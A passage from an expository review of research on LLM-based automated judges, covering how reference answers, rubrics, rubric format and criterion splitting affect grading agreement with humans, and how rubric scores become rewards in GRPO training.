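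A model answer's weakness is that it follows only one line of reasoning. In the BenGER benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge compared each case solution with a model answer and also used ten general criteria. Its marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average marks of three human reviewers. According to Nagl, the judge disagreed with the reviewers most about presentation and about conclusions reached by a different route from the model answer's.

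For the woman's question, a specialist might write a model answer that recommends a carer in the father's own home. A judge could then mark down a well-argued reply for a trial stay because it reaches a different conclusion. Both answers would meet a criterion such as "gives reasons that fit what the father wants".

Automated judges can also suppress a minority view when experts disagree. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which three examiners disagreed because the marking regulation did not cover a point. Of 26 automated judges, 22 gave scores at or near the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible. Adding more judges to such a panel would only make the majority reading look better supported.

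### Law exams with both kinds of guidance

Law exams allow more than one defensible answer, but examiners still write a sample solution and often a points scheme. Researchers can give an automated judge either document or both. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, 2026) tested 27 language models on grading students' solutions to German legal cases, adding the documents step by step.

With both the sample solution and the points scheme, quadratic-weighted kappa reached 0.91 in public law and 0.60 in criminal law. Nagl reports 0.58 and 0.31, respectively, with neither document. For GPT-5, the points scheme helped more than the sample solution, and both together helped most.

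This looks like the reverse of Lin's result, where the official answer mattered and the criteria didn't. The length of the answers may explain the difference. The official answer to a four-point geography question contains nearly everything a marker needs to award the points, but a sample solution to a legal case can run to many pages without showing how many points each section is worth. The Munich experiment is consistent with this explanation, since the points scheme helped human markers who already had an outline of the solution.

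The figure of 0.91 needs some caution because the 16 public-law scripts came from the same Munich experiment, and their wide range of grades makes high agreement easier. The scripts were also graded against Heidebach's own marks, which came from the points scheme, so a judge given the scheme had the same weights as Heidebach. The criminal-law test used research assistants' grades on 71 take-home papers, and its 0.60 is probably closer to what an examiner could expect on an ordinary batch.

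The documents that raised GPT-5's agreement with the human graders lowered GPT-5.1's. With so few scripts, a handful of changed grades can move kappa noticeably, so chance may be part of the explanation. GPT-5.1 might also have applied the scheme too literally and refused points that an examiner would give for a roughly correct argument. Uniform strictness would lower kappa but not the rank correlation, so comparing the two would help separate these explanations. Until someone does, a developer who replaces a judge with a newer version should check the new judge against human graders and not assume that the old prompt still helps.

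Results were more consistent on American exams. Cope and colleagues, whose study Nagl reviews, had GPT-5 mark 205 scripts from four law-school finals. When told only to grade them, GPT-5 gave marks that correlated 0.66 to 0.80 with the professor's, depending on the exam. With the professor's rubric, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.93.

Here too, the rubric may bring the judge closer to one person's priorities without making it more accurate. When a professor marked one question a second time, the two sets of human marks were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, though the difference was not statistically significant. A review of the largest disagreements on the exams found mistakes by both the professor and the model. Some of the remaining gap therefore comes from the professor's mistakes, which a judge would have to reproduce to match the professor's marks exactly.

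### One general rubric, four judges

The law exams had rubrics for particular cases. A general rubric gives the judge much less information, and its effect depends more on the judge and the work it is grading.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on the work of research agents, AI systems that search for information over many steps and then write a long report. The researchers took an agent's work and had a language model insert one fault, such as a claim that the evidence didn't support. Two people checked each pair of original and damaged versions. A judge then scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the original the higher score. The judge gave either a single overall score or separate scores for general qualities, such as relevance and faithfulness to the evidence, and the researchers averaged the separate scores.

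The table shows the percentage of faults that four judges detected, first without the rubric and then with it. The judges read either the whole work or only the passage or step that contained the fault.

| Judge | Whole report | One passage of it | Whole reasoning record | One step of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 → 14.5 | 25.4 → 34.0 | 3.6 → 0.7 | 25.7 → 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 → 39.5 | 37.6 → 45.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 34.3 → 21.4 |
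| GPT-5.4 | 32.0 → 38.0 | 34.8 → 55.3 | 22.9 → 37.1 | 56.4 → 55.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 12.5 → 32.5 | 23.2 → 56.9 | 25.0 → 24.1 | 55.7 → 55.4 |

The rubric helped every judge assess reports, but it helped only GPT-5.4 assess the record of the agent's reasoning, and only when GPT-5.4 read the whole record. It made the two weaker judges worse at assessing single steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge reading a long record has to find the relevant evidence, distinguish similar qualities and give several consistent scores, and that a weak judge can't do all of this at once.

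The researchers count a tie as a failure, such as when a judge gives both versions 8 out of 10, and this may exaggerate how much a rubric helps on reports. It is presumably also why Qwen3-32B detected none of the faults in whole reasoning records. A rubric makes ties less likely, because a one-point drop on any quality lowers the average. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a finer scale rather than better judgement. The finer scale can't explain all of the improvement, since it did little for most judges on the reasoning records. Counting ties as half right, as JudgmentBench did, would show how much of the improvement remained.

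The best result in the table is only 56.9%, so a general rubric won't make a judge notice an unsupported claim reliably. Wang and colleagues deliberately made the faults small and local, so the figures don't show that these judges overlook nearly half of all serious errors.

### Rubrics the judge writes for itself

Expert rubrics take a long time to write. For PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark that Nagl reviews, each item and its rubric took about three hours of an expert's time. The obvious way to save this time is to have the judge write its own rubric for each question before it marks the answers.

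Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared this with using no rubric and with using one written by people. They used 1,147 pairs of responses to requests about general topics, coding, science and safety. People had already chosen the response they preferred in each pair. For each request, two annotators each wrote a rubric of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer combined their versions. Most rubrics had four to six criteria. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the response that people preferred.

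| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek-v3.2 improved by 19 points when it wrote its own rubric, but most of the other judges improved by less than 5. A human rubric added another 22 to 28 points. The source of the rubric mattered more than the strength of the judge, since GPT-4o-mini with a human rubric did better than Gemini-3-Pro with its own.

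These gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs that were likely to mislead a judge, for example because the worse response was at least one and a half times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident. They also used the faulty reasoning of some judge models to pick difficult pairs. That is why two judges without a rubric scored below the 50% expected from guessing. This selection favours cases where a judge's own idea of what matters leads it to the wrong choice, and a rubric based on that idea will tend to fail in the same cases.

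Still, RubricBench's standard is a human preference between whole responses, so its result suggests that the human criteria captured much of what people cared about. Agreement on single criteria can't provide evidence of this. The rubric writers and the people who chose the responses may have shared some mistakes, but the writers couldn't tailor a criterion to the winning response.

### Why more computation does not close the gap

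Zhang and colleagues found that giving the judges more computing time didn't help. GPT-4o-mini chose the preferred response 48.0% of the time with 4 of its own rubrics for each request, and 46.8% of the time with 32. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% however many of its own rubrics it had. Asking a judge to revise its rubric repeatedly didn't help either. But with only two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%.

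If a judge left out important criteria at random, some of 32 attempts should have included them. The flat results suggest that the judge left out the same ones every time, or that the useless criteria outweighed the useful ones. Across five methods of generating rubrics, 54 to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, and the methods recovered only 26 to 54% of the human criteria. A rubric of five criteria can omit sensible ones (Sadler collected more than 50 for essays), so Zhang and colleagues go too far in calling the unmatched criteria hallucinations.

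In one of their examples, a user asked what savings 120,000 would produce over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the reply to point this out and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic but not whether the reply asked for the rate, so it rewarded a reply that assumed 3%.

The same thing could easily happen with the father's falls. A judge that misses their link to the new tablet when reading Reply A would probably also miss it when writing a rubric beforehand. Its rubric may remind it to consider the woman's job and the cost of care, but it could already identify those as relevant. An expert's criterion about the tablet supplies the missing link, and checking whether a reply advises a medical review is much easier than recognising that it should.

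Rubrics written partly by people may therefore be more promising than better prompts. CheckEval, the generating method that recovered the most human criteria, starts from broad criteria that people chose. Nagl cites an essay-marking study in which rubrics that a model had refined against human scores worked as well as detailed rubrics written by people. But Nagl also cites work in which language models reduced agreement by elaborating human rubrics, so an expert would still need to check the model's additions.

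### Good criteria, wrong verdict

With human rubrics, no judge in RubricBench scored above 85.3%. People's preferences are partly arbitrary, so no judge could reach 100%, but some of the shortfall came from how the judges used the criteria.

In one case, a user wanted some code replaced, and the human rubric required a complete function that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one response did not include a complete function, but preferred that response anyway because it explained the problem better. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating binding criteria from optional ones. This would make clear which requirements a judge may not trade off against other strengths, though this judge had already identified the failure and discounted it.

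The Polish procurement exam described earlier is a more serious example. The automated judge had the committee's official criteria and the correct legal analysis, which is almost everything an examiner could give it, yet it gave high marks to three judgments that the committee had failed.

The committee marked with the same criteria, so the criteria alone can't have determined its marks. Its members also shared a sense of which errors are fatal, much like the standards that Wiliam thought markers learn from one another. Nagl notes that nobody has tested whether a written rule about fatal errors would have caught these errors.

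Three judgments are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why developers should test a judge on work that experts have failed. Nagl describes a Brazilian bar-exam benchmark whose developers checked their judge against official marks on three candidates' scripts, all of which had passed.

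## How the form of a rubric changes an automated judge's scores

A developer with good criteria still has to decide how to present them to the judge. The judge can read the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time, and a criterion can be a single word or several paragraphs. Researchers who varied these choices on the same responses have got conflicting results.

Part of the conflict arises because "splitting" a rubric can mean two things. A developer can rewrite a broad rubric as a larger number of narrow criteria, which changes what the judge has to decide. Or the developer can keep the same criteria and ask about each one in a separate call, which changes only what else is in the judge's prompt.

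### One broad rubric or many narrow criteria

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, April 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, compared five methods on four sets of work that experts had already graded. The sets were school essays, chatbot replies to harmful requests, answers to specialised biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier.

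The simplest method gave the judge one undivided rubric in a single call. In "criteria decomposition", a language model broke the rubric into six or nine subcriteria, and an algorithm chose their weights. The "list of items" method suited work that already had a list of required elements. The judge answered yes or no about each element in a separate call, and the "yes" answers made up the score. In the other two methods, software rewrote the judge's instructions.

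Dev and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', and normalised it to compare errors across different scales. If normalising means dividing by the range of the scale, an error of 0.12 on essays marked from 1 to 6 is 0.6 of a point. The table shows each judge's error with the single rubric and with the split version.

| Judge | Essays, subcriteria | Harmful requests, subcriteria | Biology, one call per item | DNA orders, one call per item |
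|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |

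Splitting the rubric into subcriteria raised every judge's error on both sets where Dev and colleagues tried it. Error rose by only 0.2 to 4.4 percentage points on essays, but by 9 to 25 points on harmful requests. The same range appears in the report's headline as the amount by which the single rubric cut errors, but this is a coincidence. The headline compares these judges with weaker ones that used the same single rubric, so it doesn't measure the effect of splitting.

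Subcriteria may work poorly for the harmful requests. Three people had each decided whether a reply carried out the request, and the reply's score was the number who said yes. A plain refusal should get 0 and full compliance 3, but a weighted sum of nine subcriteria can easily give a score in between.

The weights are also suspect, because the algorithm fitted them to 85 responses that one language model had written and another had graded. Dawes estimated that each weight needs at least 15 cases, so nine subcriteria would need at least 135. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using subcriteria that a model writes and weights in this way, but much weaker evidence against using separate criteria that an expert might write.

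Having a language model rewrite the rubric with more detailed rules was no safer. With the rewritten rubric for harmful requests, GPT-4o's error rose from 0.105 to 0.524. On essays, rewriting the rubric made little difference to most judges. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default, though they tested no reasoning models.

### A separate call for each criterion

In the biology column, however, asking about each required element in a separate call helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Experts had listed 1 to 22 of these elements for each question. Dev and colleagues warn that this pattern may be chance. That seems too cautious for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell by 0.108, nearly three times the standard error we get from the published intervals. But separate calls made all five judges worse on the DNA orders.

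Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested the effect of separate calls more directly by keeping the criteria the same. In one test, two automated judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and three experts answered the same yes-or-no questions about whether a response had followed each part of an instruction. With all the questions in one call, the rank correlation with the experts was 0.167 for GPT-4o and 0.166 for Llama. With a separate call for each question, the correlations were 0.464 and 0.445. The judges leaned heavily towards "yes" when they saw all the questions together.

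On school essays the benefit was smaller and depended on the judge. Human markers had scored the essays on a total of 13 traits, such as organisation and word choice, across three writing tasks. Separate calls brought Llama's scores significantly closer to the markers' scores on 11 traits and significantly further away on none. For GPT-4o, separate calls were significantly better on six traits and significantly worse on four.

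### Rubric interference

If a judge gives different verdicts when it scores the criteria together in one call and when it scores them in separate calls, the criteria must be affecting one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference, meaning that the verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the same call, although the response hasn't changed. For example, whether Reply A's line about unsteadiness being normal at 81 deals with the falls doesn't depend on the other criteria. But a judge affected by interference might pass the line when "deals with the falls" is the only criterion, and fail it just after noticing that the reply ignores the father's wishes.

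The paper describes four tests for interference:

- Judge a criterion alone, then as part of the full rubric.
- Judge it in a small set of criteria, then in a larger set that contains the small one.
- Shuffle the order of the criteria.
- Add criteria that belong to some other conversation and have no bearing on this one.

A judge without interference would give the criterion the same verdict every time.

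On HealthBench, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B gave 88.7% of criteria the same verdict whether it judged them alone or as part of the full rubric. But every verdict stayed the same in only 36% of conversations. This is close to the 34% (0.887⁹) expected if each conversation has nine criteria and their verdicts change independently. Random variation can't explain the changes, because repeated runs of the same judgement agreed at least 98% of the time.

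Interference grew with the length of the rubric. On questions about research, where each criterion was scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores changed by an average of 0.20 when it judged two criteria together and 0.36 when it judged eight. Adding irrelevant criteria also changed its scores, and only 20% of the answers it judged kept all their scores.

The change in scores when a judge scores criteria together overlaps with the halo effect but is broader, because the scores don't always move in the same direction. In the paper's worked example, a judge gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it scored them separately. When it scored them together, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2.

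These results don't show that a judge's verdict is correct when it sees a criterion alone. On HealthBench, the paper checks accuracy only against another automated judge, GPT-4.1. The two larger Qwen models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged criteria one at a time (83.0% compared with 81.5% for Qwen3-32B), but the two smallest judges agreed with it more often when they read the whole rubric (77.3% compared with 72.9% for Qwen3-8B). Reading one criterion can help a judge interpret another. For example, a judge can use a criterion about the new tablet to work out what "deals with the falls" should mean.

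The researchers also trained judges to give the same verdict on a criterion whether they saw it alone or with the rest of the rubric. This made Qwen3-8B much more consistent on HealthBench, but its agreement with GPT-4.1 when judging whole rubrics fell from 77.3% to 73.1%, because it had learned to reproduce the verdicts it gave on isolated criteria, including the poor ones.

Huynh and colleagues' essay data provide a limited check against human marks. For one writing task, GPT-4o scored four traits in a single call, and its correlation with human markers fell from 0.696 on the first trait to 0.595 on the third, language. GPT-4o also agreed least with the markers on language when it scored each trait in a separate call, but the drop was smaller, from 0.673 to 0.627. So a little under half of the fall would probably have happened anyway, and the rest may come from judging the traits together.

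### Comparing two answers on each criterion

So far the judge has scored one response at a time. To choose between two responses, the developer can also ask the judge which is better on each criterion.

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of judging 3,785 pairs of answers to coding requests, for which people had voted for one answer or a tie. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, matched the vote in 60.4% of cases when it compared the two answers overall. It matched 55.0% when it scored each answer alone on criteria that a model had generated for the request, and the higher total won. It matched 61.8% when it compared the two answers on each criterion.

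The question about the father shows why scoring replies separately can lose information. Reply A and Reply B both meet "deals with the falls" under the original rubric, so that criterion doesn't separate them. A judge asked which reply deals with the falls better is much more likely to notice that only B mentions the tablet.

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the gap of 6.8 points between the two criterion methods is far too large to be chance, though the gain of 1.4 points over an overall comparison may well be. The criterion methods differ in how they reach a result as well as in the comparison. As Li and colleagues describe their method, the judge reads its own verdicts on the criteria and then makes an overall choice, whereas the older method adds up scores. Some of the 6.8 points could therefore come from replacing the sum with a final judgement, as in Kahneman's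 structured method.

With further additions the method reached 66.3%. The most important addition was written guidance about what people care about in code, extracted by another model from human votes on separate examples. The weakest judge, Kimi-VL-A3B, gained most from the full method, rising from 46.5% to 60.7%. For Qwen, the guidance helped more than splitting the decision into criteria. Guidance alone raised its plain overall comparison from 60.4% to 64.4%, while criteria without guidance raised it only to 62.2%.

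### Full descriptions or just the names of traits

A rubric can name a criterion in a single word, such as "cohesion", or describe each level of it in a paragraph. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared the two forms in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, using nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. In one collection, each essay had a single overall score. The other two contained essays by learners of English, one scored on six traits and the other on three. The table gives the quadratic-weighted kappa between each judge's scores and the human scores, first when the judge had only the scale and any trait names, then when it had the full rubric text.

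| Judge | Overall score | Six traits | Three traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 → 0.601 | 0.321 → 0.235 | 0.414 → 0.394 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 → 0.592 | 0.201 → 0.214 | 0.371 → 0.342 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 → 0.463 | 0.184 → 0.173 | 0.267 → 0.216 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.117 → 0.299 | 0.070 → 0.100 | 0.091 → 0.074 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.137 → 0.261 | 0.078 → 0.078 | 0.123 → 0.100 |

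With the full rubric text, every judge did better at giving overall scores and worse at scoring the three-trait essays. On the six-trait essays, two judges did worse, two did better and one did not change. Kucia and colleagues suggest that a long rubric for several traits gives the judge too many instructions at once, which would be a form of interference. The six-trait rubric had 30 paragraphs, one for each of the five levels of each trait. But the overall scores and the trait scores come from different essays and different markers, so another difference between the collections could explain the results.

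There is a simpler explanation for the best judge, since uniform harshness also lowers weighted kappa. With quadratic weights,

κ = 2rσₕσⱼ / (σₕ² + σⱼ² + d²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, σₕ and σⱼ are their standard deviations, and d is the average difference between them. Kucia and colleagues publish everything except r for Llama 3.1 70B, so we can work it out approximately.

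On cohesion, kappa dropped from 0.566 to 0.412 with the full text. The average score fell from 0.12 below the human markers' average to 0.55 below, while r stayed at about 0.59. Averaged over the six traits, r was 0.51 with trait names and 0.50 with full descriptions. Over the three traits, it was 0.47 in both cases. For overall scores, the full text raised kappa, but r barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61.

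The full rubric hardly changed how well this judge ranked the essays. It made the judge score separate traits more harshly, but for overall scores the judge was more lenient and used more of the scale. The two versions would be about equally good for choosing the best essays, but the difference matters for deciding who passes. The developer could remove much of that difference by adding a constant to the scores. Kucia and colleagues recommend such corrections and find that five human-marked essays are usually enough to detect the harshness on the six-trait essays, though measuring it precisely would take more.

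### Why the results on splitting conflict

The same distinction applies to the experiments on splitting. A method that made the judge uniformly harsher would look worse on Dev and colleagues' error measure but not on Huynh and colleagues' rank correlation. Some of the apparent disagreement between the two studies could disappear if each used both measures.

Whether to judge criteria together or separately also depends on whether the developer wants a total or a diagnosis. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and judging them together changes each verdict 11.3% of the time, as it did for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. If the changes go in either direction at random, the typical change in the total is √(10 × 0.113), or about one point out of ten, but about 70% of responses will have at least one changed verdict. A developer who only needs the total may decide that ten separate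 calls aren't worthwhile. They are more useful to a student who wants to know which part of an essay to fix. In the worked example of interference, comprehension gained a point and factual support lost one, so their sum was still 6.

Totals are unreliable if the changes all go in the same direction. This probably happened with the instruction-following questions, where the judges tended to answer "yes" and so gave good and bad responses similar scores.

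Scoring each criterion in a separate call makes more sense for longer rubrics, because interference between criteria increased as their number rose from two to eight. The biology lists, which had up to 22 items, fit this pattern only for the smaller judges.

The evidence is mixed on whether weak judges need more splitting. The biology results support the idea, but the results on the DNA orders and on Huynh and colleagues' essays don't. On the DNA orders, every judge did worse with separate calls. On the essays, Llama gained more from separate calls than GPT-4o did, although Llama already agreed with people better on overall scores. Larger models also didn't consistently show less interference. Qwen3-32B was steadier than Qwen3-8B on HealthBench but less steady on the research questions.

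### Examples, context and complexity

Huynh and colleagues also tried to improve the criteria by adding background and three scored sample essays, one good, one middling and one poor. They kept the separate calls. GPT-4o moved significantly closer to the human markers on all 13 traits. On word choice, for example, its correlation rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama was significantly better on two traits and worse on three, with no clear change on the other eight. They added the background and samples together, so we can't tell which helped GPT-4o.

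Neither judge gained significantly from examples on the instruction-following questions, where the samples answered other instructions and had their own yes-or-no questions. A sample reply about changing careers would be similarly unhelpful to a judge deciding whether Reply A takes up what the father wants.

More examples did not always improve GPT-4o's scoring. The original rubrics for overall essay scores came with 10 to 18 samples. Cutting these to three made its scoring significantly worse on two writing tasks and better on the third. Only the samples for the first two tasks came with explanations of their scores, so losing some of those explanations may be why GPT-4o did worse on them.

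The paper's conclusion that complex rubrics lower agreement is less secure, because it rests on differences between the writing tasks. For the task with the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people better on nearly all the traits than on the overall score. For the other two tasks, agreement was usually higher on the overall score. But even with the complicated rubric, Llama agreed with people better on the overall score than on any trait in a single call. The human trait scores and overall scores also came from different markers.

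### Making judges agree without making them right

Since a few examples can change a judge's scores this much, a developer might look for the rubric clauses on which several judges disagree and clarify them, which requires no human marking. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this method with five judges from three companies.

An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first broke each rubric into small clauses. The judges applied every clause to a set of practice responses, and Han and Kim calculated how often each pair of judges disagreed. The editor then rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to half of those for each quality and at most five. It could see the responses that had divided the judges and the reasons they gave, but it never saw human scores. Where possible, the new clause came with examples of responses that all five judges had passed or failed.

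Han and Kim then compared the new rubric with the original on fresh responses. They also made a control version, in which the same editor rewrote the same number of clauses in the same way, but picked them at random from those not selected for the new rubric. They needed this control because judges might agree more after any rewriting with examples. If rewriting the disputed clauses raises agreement more than rewriting the others, the choice of clauses must matter.

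It did matter for summaries of news stories. Krippendorff's alpha among the five judges rose from 0.577 with the original rubric to 0.646, which was 0.074 higher than with the control. The control had examples on more clauses (16 of 23, compared with 12 of 23), so examples can't explain the difference.

The judges' average scores got no closer to those of three human experts. The rank correlation with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a large improvement is unlikely. The control agreed with the experts slightly better than the version with clarified clauses (0.516 compared with 0.494), though this difference could be chance. Before any rewriting, breaking the rubric into clauses had slightly lowered agreement among the judges and had no detectable effect on agreement with the experts.

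The procedure had no clear effect of either kind on medical conversations from HealthBench or on a set of chatbot dialogues. The HealthBench result is weak evidence, because the editor rewrote only 5 of 34 criteria and these covered 15% of the verdicts.

Rewording a criterion can make judges agree more without making them more accurate. An editor could settle the doubt about whether Reply B's trial stay is "an alternative to moving him in" by adding "temporary stays count". All five judges would then give Reply B the two points. But if the specialist who wrote the criterion was thinking of carers in the father's own home, the new wording would make some judges award points they had been right to refuse.

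In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, automated judges agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven sets of work that had graded levels. On one set of chatbot replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. Noisy labels could explain part of this gap, since on four of the six sets with several raters, the judges agreed with the labels better than individual raters agreed with the other raters. But noise can't explain the gap on learners' essays, where agreement was 0.50 between raters and only 0.18 between judges and labels.

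Two of Han and Kim's judges made the same mistake on a clear criterion, which a reply met only if it did *not* ask the user for more information. Both judges marked the criterion as met for a test reply that consisted entirely of such questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the reply should fail, then gave the opposite verdict. A search for disputed clauses could miss a mistake like this if the other judges made it too.

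Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a few human labels or the original marking instructions to decide what the clauses mean. For the trial stay, that would mean asking the specialist who wrote the criterion one question.

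## Training models on rubric scores

A developer who uses a rubric only to compare chatbots can fix a bad criterion and score the replies again. But if the developer trains a model on the scores, the bad criterion has already changed how the model writes. Training also depends on different properties of the judge, because it uses the differences between scores and ignores how high they are overall.

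### How a rubric becomes a training signal

The usual procedure is a 2024 method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy, which is the model in training, receives a question and writes several replies. These differ because the software picks each word partly at random. An automated judge scores every reply against the rubric, which the policy never sees. The software then converts each score into an "advantage":

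advantage = (score − group's mean score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change, though a limit on each update stops the policy from changing too much at once. The policy then answers new questions, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the policy answers the woman's question with four replies seen earlier, and the judge scores them with the later rubric, which gives 5 of its 10 points for advising a medical review of the tablet. The scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.21.

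| Reply | Rubric score | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply B | 0.80 | +0.30 | +1.41 |
| Improved Reply A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply D | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply A | 0.20 | −0.30 | −1.41 |

The policy becomes more likely to write like B and less likely to write like the original A. It learns nothing from D, which had the best single piece of advice, or from the improved A, which left that advice out. The points for these two replies add up to the same total, so training treats them as equal.

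A criterion that all four replies meet, or that none of them meets, doesn't affect the differences between their scores. If the policy never mentions the tablet, it can't learn to do so from the five points for a medical review. The rubric can only reinforce good advice that the policy already gives occasionally.

A judge that is equally harsh on every reply doesn't harm training, because subtracting the mean score removes the harshness. The full rubric text made the best essay judge harsher on separate traits, but this would hardly matter for training.

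Random errors can do more harm within a group. If four replies are equally good but the judge wrongly gives one an extra point, that reply gets an advantage of 1.73, which is more than B's, because dividing by the group's small standard deviation magnifies the error. Over thousands of groups, errors like this mostly cancel out, but a consistent preference for long or confident replies doesn't.

Training also assigns one advantage to the whole reply, so it reinforces B's bluntness along with its advice. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured the same problem in mathematics and found that 18% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong.

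### A reward model trained on overall preferences

In the same procedure, a developer can replace the judge and rubric with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry model from comparative judgement, so the difference between two replies' scores predicts how often people would prefer one to the other.

Once trained, a reward model can score replies to any question without written criteria. It can also respond to unlisted qualities, such as the tact with which a reply raises the husband's doubts. But its criteria are hidden in its parameters, and they include whatever else swayed people's choices. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that these models pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, and need many comparisons to train on.

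A developer who learns about the tablet can correct a rubric-based reward by adding one line to the rubric. To correct a reward model, the developer would need new pairs in which people noticed the tablet, and would then have to retrain the model.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. The rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. During training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 replies to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

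In one baseline, the judge gave each reply a mark from 1 to 10 with no guidance. In another, it compared the reply with the reference answer before giving the mark. A third version used the same short list of general criteria for every question.

The medical models were tested on HealthBench, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice test. Models trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, than models trained with the unguided judge. They also had a small but consistent advantage over models trained with the judge that had the reference answer. Training with general criteria produced worse results than training with criteria written for each question.

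A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The judge always gave an overall score, but the guidance it received varied.

| Judge's guidance during training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
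| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the top and bottom rows. Turning it into a rubric adds the other 4.2. This resembles Lin's finding that an official answer helps a judge more than anything else, except that here the criteria also helped.

The paper's weakest rubric method scored 32.0%, and the reference-answer baseline scored 31.7%. The paper claims that even this method "significantly surpasses" the baseline, but a gap that small could easily be chance. What appears to be the same recipe scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another in the same paper, so differences of about a point mean little.

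The woman's question has no reference answer, so the relevant comparison is between a judge given only a rubric written by another model, without expert help, and a judge given no guidance. The policy trained with the rubric judge did much better, scoring 32.0% against 23.9%.

That seems to conflict with RubricBench, where human rubrics helped judges far more than the judges' own rubrics did. In this experiment, policies trained on rubrics from six different models, none of which saw the reference answers, scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, close to the physicians' 34.8%. The results probably differ because RubricBench selected pairs that were likely to mislead a judge, whereas a policy in training writes ordinary replies, and many of its faults are easy to see. A self-written rubric may correct those faults and still fail on the falls and the tablet.

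Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Across judges of different sizes, policies scored 25.0 to 27.9% when trained with rubrics and 22.0 to 25.4% when trained without them. The gain was largest, at 4.7 points, with the weakest judge, Qwen-7B-Instruct.

### Adding up the criteria or giving one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues turned verdicts into rewards in two ways. In the "explicit" version, the judge decided each criterion separately and a formula added up the weights. An essential criterion counted 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. In the "implicit" version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the reply a single mark from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall, and Gunjal and colleagues describe sums of fixed weights as potentially brittle.

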